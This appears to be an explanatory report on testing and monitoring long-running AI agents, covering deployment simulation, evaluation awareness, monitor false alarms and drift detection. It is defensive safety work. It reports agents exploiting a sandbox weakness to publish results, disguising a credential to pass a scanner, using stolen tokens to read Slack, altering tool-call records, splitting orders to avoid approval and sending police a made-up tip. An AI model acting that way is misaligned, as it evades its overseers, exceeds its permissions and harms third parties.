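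A model might also treat its own past actions differently from another model's. To test this, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt so that it appeared to have asked for low emissions from the start. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched reliably. In one run, Claude with reasoning wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", although its earlier actions had followed the original prompt.

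Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift, yet it switched goals after its own history. A tester therefore can't assume that results from another model's history are always too harsh or always too lenient. The difference doesn't prove that models copy other models more readily than themselves, because GPT-4o-mini's history showed an agent gradually giving way to pressure, while in the test with Gemini's own history, the new prompt contradicted the whole history.

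Chen's experiment with summaries is clearer evidence that it matters which model wrote a history. GLM broke the rules about eight times as often when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries as from its own.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses recorded histories on a much larger scale to forecast how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

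1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeping each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

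Random sampling makes the forecast possible because, unlike a red team's inputs, a random sample of real conversations contains difficult requests about as often as users make them.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or misstating what a tool returned. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had revised their software after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

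The simplest thing for a developer to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts seven times (54%).

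That gap comes from only five cases on which the two methods differed. Three of these concerned extremist content, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation scores 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts score 16 of 27.

The forecast rates were usually fairly close. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. But some errors were far larger. These are the rates per 100,000 responses for five kinds of misbehaviour:

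| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast for the rate of this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error for GPT-5.4. It predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled.

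### The previous-rate baseline

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues predicted that their forecasts would beat this baseline, but for GPT-5.4 they did not. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the baseline. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because selecting those cases guarantees that the baseline is off by at least that factor in each one. A developer deciding whether to release a model also doesn't know which rates will change.

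Still, a baseline that assumes no change can never warn of one, whereas the simulation correctly predicted that misstated tool results would triple. However, a developer who trusted the simulation on calculator hacking would have been falsely reassured. The forecasts are useful as warnings, but a low forecast is a poor reason to drop other tests.

Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment to find where the errors came from. If the simulation were perfect, misbehavior would be as common in these responses as in the real ones. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test software and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Changing from GPT-5.4's prefixes to GPT-5.2's had less effect. If the test software had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

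This is good evidence that an older model's history can be a fair test in chat. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are close relatives, and Williams and colleagues sampled ordinary conversations, whereas Menon and colleagues chose a drifting run by a much weaker model.

The search for new misbehaviour is harder to judge because it has been tested on only one example, and a fairly common one. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that their automated search would have caught it before release. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in that ChatGPT traffic.

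OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has only a 63% chance of containing at least one case. Most developers have far fewer records. If a developer replays 5,000 requests to the purchasing agent and sees no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700, even if the requests are independent.

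### Simulating an agent's tools

In chat, the next response may be only text, but an agent's response includes tool calls, and the tester has to decide what those calls return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Recorded results may not fit, because the new model may make different calls. If the old purchasing agent searched for "A4 paper" and the new one searches for "printer paper, 500 sheets", the record has no results for the second search.

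Williams and colleagues had another language model supply the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded trajectories from OpenAI employees using Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the records, GPT-5.5 wrote the new responses, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original trajectory, so that an identical call could return the same result and a similar call a plausible variation
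- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could safely run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The measure of realism was how often a judge model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one when shown both. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help. Guessing would give 50%, so with all four kinds the judge couldn't tell the two apart, though another judge might notice something it missed.

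OpenAI now uses the method before releases. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to be chance. In one of the 34, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

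A random sample contains few situations as awkward as that one, so testers can also choose where runs start. In another test in the same system card, each run begins just after a barrier such as an "access denied" error has stopped the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Starting there tests the behaviour efficiently. To get a rate for deployment, a developer would have to multiply these rates by how often agents meet such barriers. According to the system card, this test covers mostly low-stakes situations and leaves out safeguards that might have stopped the agent.

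Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same method to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for ChatGPT based on this data were less accurate than those based on recent private data, with an average error of about 2.4 instead of 1.75, but still informative. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they are a poor substitute for records of an agent working for weeks.

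### One new response after an old history

Deployment Simulation generates only one new response from each prefix. An agent's response covers everything it does between a user's message and its final reply, so it can include many tool calls. For the purchasing agent, it would usually take about four steps. The test ends there, so it doesn't show how the new model would handle the later consequences of its actions.

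Suppose the purchasing agent's old model logged every order correctly, and its new model gets the price wrong in 1 log entry out of 20. By the third Wednesday, the agent has logged 12 orders. If the agent had used the new model from the start, there would be a 46% chance of at least one wrong entry by then, and the agent might overspend as a result. In the replay, the new model reads in the old model's accurate log that $455 is already spent, and refuses to order the keyboard. Replaying earlier requests could reveal wrong entries if a grader compares each new entry with the order, but no single replay would contain both the wrong entry and the overspending.

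The method can therefore detect a history-dependent failure if the old model's history already contains the cause, and it can detect a new error when the new model makes it. It cannot show how the new model's own errors, summaries and habits would build up over three weeks, and this buildup matters most for history-dependent failures.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one response may not capture how a user and a model adapt to each other, but they report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is a reason to doubt that the missing turns matter much in chat, and it fits their finding that replacing the new model's prefixes with the old model's usually had a small effect.

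This is weak evidence about long-running agents. The tracked misbehaviour was a kind that a grader can see in a single response, and errors in the test software may have hidden any benefit from the extra turns. In chat, a model's earlier work is mostly text in the conversation, but the purchasing agent also leaves behind notes, orders and emails, and compaction repeatedly rewrites its context. The experiments on Codex tested whether the tools looked realistic, but they too generated only the final turn.

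One remedy is to let the new model continue for longer. If the harness compacts once a day, the new model will write its own summary after the first day and work from it on the second. However, the colleagues' recorded messages soon stop fitting what the new model has done. If the old agent ordered headsets and the new one refuses, a colleague may still thank it for them in the next recorded email. The tester then has to simulate the staff as well, and the test becomes a long simulated run that starts in week three.

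The tester can use fewer tokens by having the new model regenerate only the summaries. The tester feeds it the recorded steps one day at a time, and it writes all twelve summaries, each building on the last. This takes around 3 million tokens, about a twentieth of what a full run uses. Any omissions from the summaries are then the new model's, although the recorded actions are still the old model's.

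### Evaluation awareness

Recorded histories also look more real than invented scenarios. This matters because a model that recognises a test (called evaluation awareness) may behave better than it would in use, as Fable 5.2 did.

Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. They also searched for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, such as how a task will be graded. The table compares real use with the simulation and with two sets of conventional tests, one for scheming, such as sabotage or deception, and one for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

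| Measure | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 27% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% | 76% |

The separate copy seemed to rely on obvious signs that real conversations seldom contain, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

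Those figures come from chat with a model that is several releases old. In the Codex replay for GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models produced those records, so part of the gap may exist because Astra is more likely to mention tests in any setting. But a judge also picked the simulated run as the real one only 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat recognisable.

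This could make Astra's low number of serious flags misleading. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the check can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without writing it down.

Anthropic has some evidence that this can happen. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal representations seem to largely separate tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

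Awareness is far more common in invented scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in six scenarios of its own and found awareness in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure rose to 51%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

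For long deployments, this is a problem for the remedy of letting the model continue, because every simulated result after the real prefix is another chance for the model to notice something odd. If each result had a 1% chance of giving the test away, the test would be exposed in 4% of four-step replays and 87% of five-day continuations of 200 steps.

### Replaying the purchasing agent's weeks

Recorded histories are useful for measuring misread prices. The tester can give the new model 3,000 real catalogue pages from the logs, each with the rest of its original input, and compare the model's readings with the suppliers' confirmations. Real pages include odd layouts that testers would not think to invent. Because the records cover every day of the deployment, the tester can also check whether misreadings become more common as the history grows.

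For the supplier email, the tester selects week-three requests for a quote, including some from offices where the summary had omitted the rule. If the old summaries omit the rule 22% of the time, as in the earlier example, the replay produces a violation in about 9% of cases. But the true rate is 0.8% if the new model's own summaries would omit the rule only 2% of the time, so the tester should first replay the summary step with the new model. The tester also needs records from many offices, since a hundred requests from one office share the same history.

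The three headset orders are harder to catch. A replay of the original request for $240 worth of headsets would end after the new model's first response, which might contain just one $80 order and look normal. If the old agent also split the order, the tester can start from the following Tuesday, when the history already contains two orders, and see whether the new model places the third. This doesn't work if the old agent asked the manager for approval, because the history then contains no split orders to start from.

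To reproduce the duplicate toner order, the tester needs both purchasing agents' records from the same morning. To see what happens if only one office upgrades, the tester can regenerate that agent's response and keep the other's fixed. If both upgrade, the tester has to regenerate both responses at once and have the simulated supplier account show each agent only the orders placed before it checked. A random sample of single trajectories would contain each agent's half of the failure, but probably never both together.

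## Monitoring agents in deployment

Monitoring means reviewing what deployed agents do. These agents reach their third week through ordinary use, whereas a tester has to create that situation artificially, with a simulated office or another model's history. With thousands of offices, the sample is usually large enough too. It is harder to get an adequate record of what the agents did and a criterion for deciding what counts as a failure. Because the emails and orders are real, failures can also cause harm that tests mostly avoid.

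### What a monitor reviews, and when

A monitor can be a fixed program, a model or a person. It can review one action at a time, a whole trajectory, or the records of many agents together, either while a session is running or afterwards. For purchasing agents, it might do the following:

| Unit of review | During the session | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Stop an email to an outside address | List last week's orders that lacked approval |
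| Whole trajectory | Pause an agent that keeps looking for ways around a refusal | Trace overspending back to a wrong log entry |
| Many agents | Hold an order that another agent has just placed | Check whether violations rose after an update |

Review can prevent a harmful action only if it takes place during the session. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live monitor that the company built after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment, the monitor blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

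Reviewing a sample of sessions works for common failures. If five sessions a day contain a violation and a reviewer reads 10% of all sessions, the reviewer has a 41% chance of seeing at least one violation each day, and should find the first within two or three days. But if a failure happens in only one session, there is a 90% chance that the reviewer won't read that session.

Reviewing whole trajectories live takes a lot of compute. A monitor that reread the purchasing agent's full history after every step would process about 900 million tokens in three weeks, fifteen times as many as the agent. Rereading it once a day would take only 24 million, but after the first week the history would no longer fit in the monitor's context window. The monitor would then have to work from extracts or summaries, which can lose information just as the agent's own summaries do. A developer can keep the manager's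 rules in the monitor's fixed prompt, but a summary may still omit Monday's headset order.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's July 2026 report gives the most detailed public account of monitoring a long-running agent. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring and saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed.

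Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, but the new model often kept trying. In an internal evaluation, it had to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and published its work. Earlier models had given up on this step, so a test with a half-hour limit would probably have shown no difference between them and the new model.

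In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. OpenAI uses this case to show that individual steps can look acceptable even when the sequence is not. The model also wrote, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner, but a check on single actions didn't use this evidence from the trajectory.

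OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, where its models had been getting worse at this.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

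To test the new monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is good evidence that limited release can expose failures that earlier tests missed. The evidence for the new monitor is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it reran, what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught, or how often the monitor interrupted legitimate work. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the replay, partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly. Every replayed situation came from a failure that someone had already found.

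The label "low severity" is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out, and a near miss like that is worth reporting. The quiet weeks after access resumed are reassuring only if the monitor would have noticed a serious circumvention.

### Turning incidents into tests

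OpenAI found that improving the model on the evaluations built from incidents made it behave more safely in production. OpenAI gives no figures, but the result is plausible because testers can draw both a failure mechanism and a realistic situation from a real incident.

Suppose an office reports that its purchasing agent emailed a supplier on day eleven. The developer saves the agent's input from just before the email, including the summary that omitted the rule, and runs the agent from that point 100 times before a fix and 100 times after. If the agent sends the email in 40 runs before the fix and none after, the 95% upper bound on the remaining failure rate in that situation is about 3%. The test doesn't measure split orders or misread prices, which need tests built from their own incidents.

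A developer who trains and tests an agent on the same incidents may only teach it those particular cases. With ten incidents, it would be safer to use six for the repairs and keep four to check whether the repairs work on other incidents.

### What staff reports leave out

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. It covered 99.9% of the traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each agent's reasoning and everything the agent had seen and done, and the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

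A thirty-minute response is fast for the purchasing agent, which takes about five steps an hour. But a coding agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take another 180 steps before anyone looked.

The monitor found agents disguising commands, using other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage or scheming. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported, plus other behaviour they had not reported.

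One objection is that staff reports are a weak test of what a monitor misses, since employees report only what they notice. Suppose that of 1,000 failures, 100 are conspicuous and 900 are subtle. A monitor that catches all the conspicuous ones and a tenth of the subtle ones catches 190, or 19%. If employees notice only conspicuous failures, the monitor will still have flagged every failure they report.

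Reading unflagged sessions at random would test the monitor more fairly, but it takes too long when failures are rare. If 1 session in 10,000 is bad and the monitor misses 5% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 unflagged sessions for each missed failure.

Planting known failures among the sessions is more practical. If the monitor flags 95 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) is 89% to 98%. That result applies only to failures like the planted ones, so the planted set should include subtle cases and some that a red team designed to escape the monitor.

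A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may also miss the same problems, or even conceal the agent's misbehavior. OpenAI addresses this by running several monitors, including older models, on each trajectory. This should help, but less than it would if the models failed independently.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when failures are rare. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 95% of bad sessions and 1% of good ones. In a million sessions, the numbers are:

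| | Bad sessions | Good sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alerts, 95 (0.94%) are real. Catching every bad session would raise that share only to 0.99%, because nearly all the alerts come from good sessions. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag at most about 1 in 10,500 good sessions.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic model card, reports that monitoring detected Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, so the rate per long session could be much higher. The figure also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

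False alerts are a bigger problem in long sessions. If a monitor checks each of the purchasing agent's 600 steps separately and wrongly flags 1% of them, 99.8% of good three-week sessions will contain at least one false alert. Even at 0.01% per step, about 6% will. A developer who tests a monitor on ten-step tasks could easily overlook this.

A second monitor can recheck the alerts. If it has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The monitors' mistakes are probably correlated, so the share of real alerts is likely to be lower.

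People then have to review the remaining alerts. At 20 minutes per alert, the original 10,094 would take about 3,400 hours. Reviewers who see many false alarms may also start dismissing real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

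### Detecting a rise in violations

A developer with many customers can also track the total number of violations, without judging individual sessions. Suppose a policy check finds an average of 5 violations a day across all the offices, and an update to the harness raises the average to 10. A single day with 10 violations isn't enough to show that the average has risen, because random variation would occasionally produce such a day even without the update.

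Cumulative-sum change detection, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over several days. Each day, the developer adds the new violations to a running sum, subtracts a fixed reference value, and resets the sum to zero if it is negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of violations on day t and k is the reference value. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the best k for detecting a rise from 5 to 10 is (10 − 5) / ln(10/5), or about 7.2. Before the rise, the sum tends to fall by 2.2 a day and so stays near zero. Afterwards it grows by 2.8 a day on average. With an alarm threshold of 15, the alarm should come about 15 / 2.8 = 5.4 days after the rise.

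In this invented example, the average rises on day 4:

| Day | Violations | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 11 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 9 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 13 | 19.8 |

The alarm goes off on day 9, the sixth day at the higher rate, although none of the daily counts is extreme. A simpler alarm that goes off at 15 violations in one day would take 12 days on average to detect the same rise.

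With a threshold of 15, false alarms would be more than 80 years apart on average if the Poisson assumption holds. It may not hold, because one confused agent can commit 20 violations in an afternoon. Counting sessions with violations, instead of individual violations, reduces this problem. A threshold of 8 would raise the alarm earlier, on the third or fourth day, but would guarantee an average of only about eight months between false alarms.

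CUSUM can miss failures that emerge over a deployment. Suppose the agents become risky in their third week, but new offices start every day. On any date, about the same number of agents are in their third week, so the daily total stays flat and the alarm never goes off. To see the problem, the developer has to group violations by how long each agent has been running. CUSUM also detects only changes in what the checks already count. If the agents have been splitting orders since launch and no check covers it, CUSUM won't detect it.

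*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no rules or labelled failures. It estimates how much a message helps predict the next one, once the message before it is known. A score of 0 means the message adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it fully determines the next message. If compaction dropped a colleague's request, the agent's next action might depend less on what the colleague wrote, and the score could fall.

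When Hafez and colleagues replaced messages with others from the same conversation, the score fell by about 87% to 92%, so it responds to broken links between messages. But the conversations contained no known faults, and all 58 conversations between a person and a language model came from one author. They did not test an alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay, so the measure is not yet a usable monitor.

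### Several agents and altered records

Reviewing trajectories one at a time can miss what agents do together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages through a shared software store. To reconstruct what happened, they had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them.

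Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them, agents had made some tool calls appear different from what ran. The alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the team couldn't rule out subtler ones. This is another reason to check the purchasing agent's orders against the supplier's records, which the agent can't alter.

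### Seventy-two days to find a false tip

Even a complete and accurate record is useless until someone reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

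Claude submitted the false tip on July 18, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and notified police on October 7. Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk tasks like this one until last. The harm was small because the tip went to spam and no detective acted on it.

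That order of review was reasonable, but it shows that failures can go unreviewed longest where nobody expects them. Claude's instructions also left a gap, because they prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't prohibit submitting forms. A live monitor that applied those instructions literally might have let the tip through.

When detection is delayed, a failure can also recur. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US government site, one in May and 19 in August. Catching the first one promptly might have prevented the other 19.

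A search of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan for incidents in its cybersecurity tests covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set in which the model also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January in that set and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

None of these failures is known to have depended on a long history, so they are evidence about delay, not about how agents change over time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

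### Whether monitoring comes too late

Monitoring finds a failure only after it has begun, whereas a test can show that an agent would send a forbidden email without a supplier receiving it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and disclosing why, but rejected monitoring as a lasting answer. He argues that if a model keeps trying to get around its restrictions, catching its attempts won't be enough as the model gets better at them.

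A live monitor can stop an email before it is sent, provided it can detect the problem from what has happened so far. It can't stop failures that look harmless until later, or any others it fails to detect. A developer has to limit the damage from those in other ways.

One option is a limited release. If the forbidden email occurs in 9% of three-week deployments, a trial in 20 offices would produce about two cases on average, with an 85% chance of at least one. Releasing to 10,000 offices immediately would produce about 900. The trial has only a 2% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 deployments, and the wider release would produce about ten such failures.

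The trial also has to last long enough for the failure to appear. If the agents are meant to run for months, the developer can start the wider release a few weeks after the trial begins, so the trial agents are always older and should show most age-related failures first.

Making actions reversible also helps. The harness could hold outgoing emails for 30 minutes, or limit orders to suppliers that accept cancellations within a day. The hold has to last at least as long as the review. Published information is much harder to take back. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

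Pausing an agent is the simplest remedy, but it can cause problems. The office may run out of paper while the agent is paused, and a pause between ordering a chair and logging the order can leave the notes wrong. OpenAI's monitor lets the user decide whether to continue, which is sensible for false alarms. But if 99 alerts in 100 are false, users may start clicking "continue" out of habit.

These measures make monitoring much more useful, but they don't replace tests before release. Developers should catch known failures that are easy to test for before those failures affect customers.

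### The purchasing agent in 10,000 offices

Monitoring gives the best data on whether misread prices become more common with time. If the agents in 1,000 offices each read four prices a day, the developer has 4,000 readings for each day since deployment and can compare each one with the supplier's confirmation. Suppose the agents misread 40 prices on their first day and 60 on their fifteenth. The increase of 20 has a standard error of about 10, so it is probably real but could be close to zero. With all 10,000 offices, a rise from 400 to 600 would leave little doubt. The developer should also check whether some offices had switched the agent off by the fifteenth day. If those offices had the most errors, the later figure would be too low.

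The developer should count every supplier email that the live address check blocks. If blocked emails are rare in the first week and common after the tenth compaction, the summaries have probably dropped the rule and may also have dropped others that no check enforces.

The three $80 headset orders are a good case for a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. OpenAI suggests asking what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, and a model given the original request for $240 worth of headsets might recognise the split without a specific rule. It could then hold Thursday's order until the manager replies. The monitor needs at least four days of history, and it will sometimes hold a legitimate second order, briefly delaying the office's purchase.

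To catch the duplicate toner order, someone has to see both agents' actions. If the two floors bought their agents from different developers, neither developer has both trajectories, but the supplier's account lists both orders. A program could check the account hourly and alert the office manager to likely duplicates. An hour's delay does little harm if the supplier accepts cancellations until the evening.
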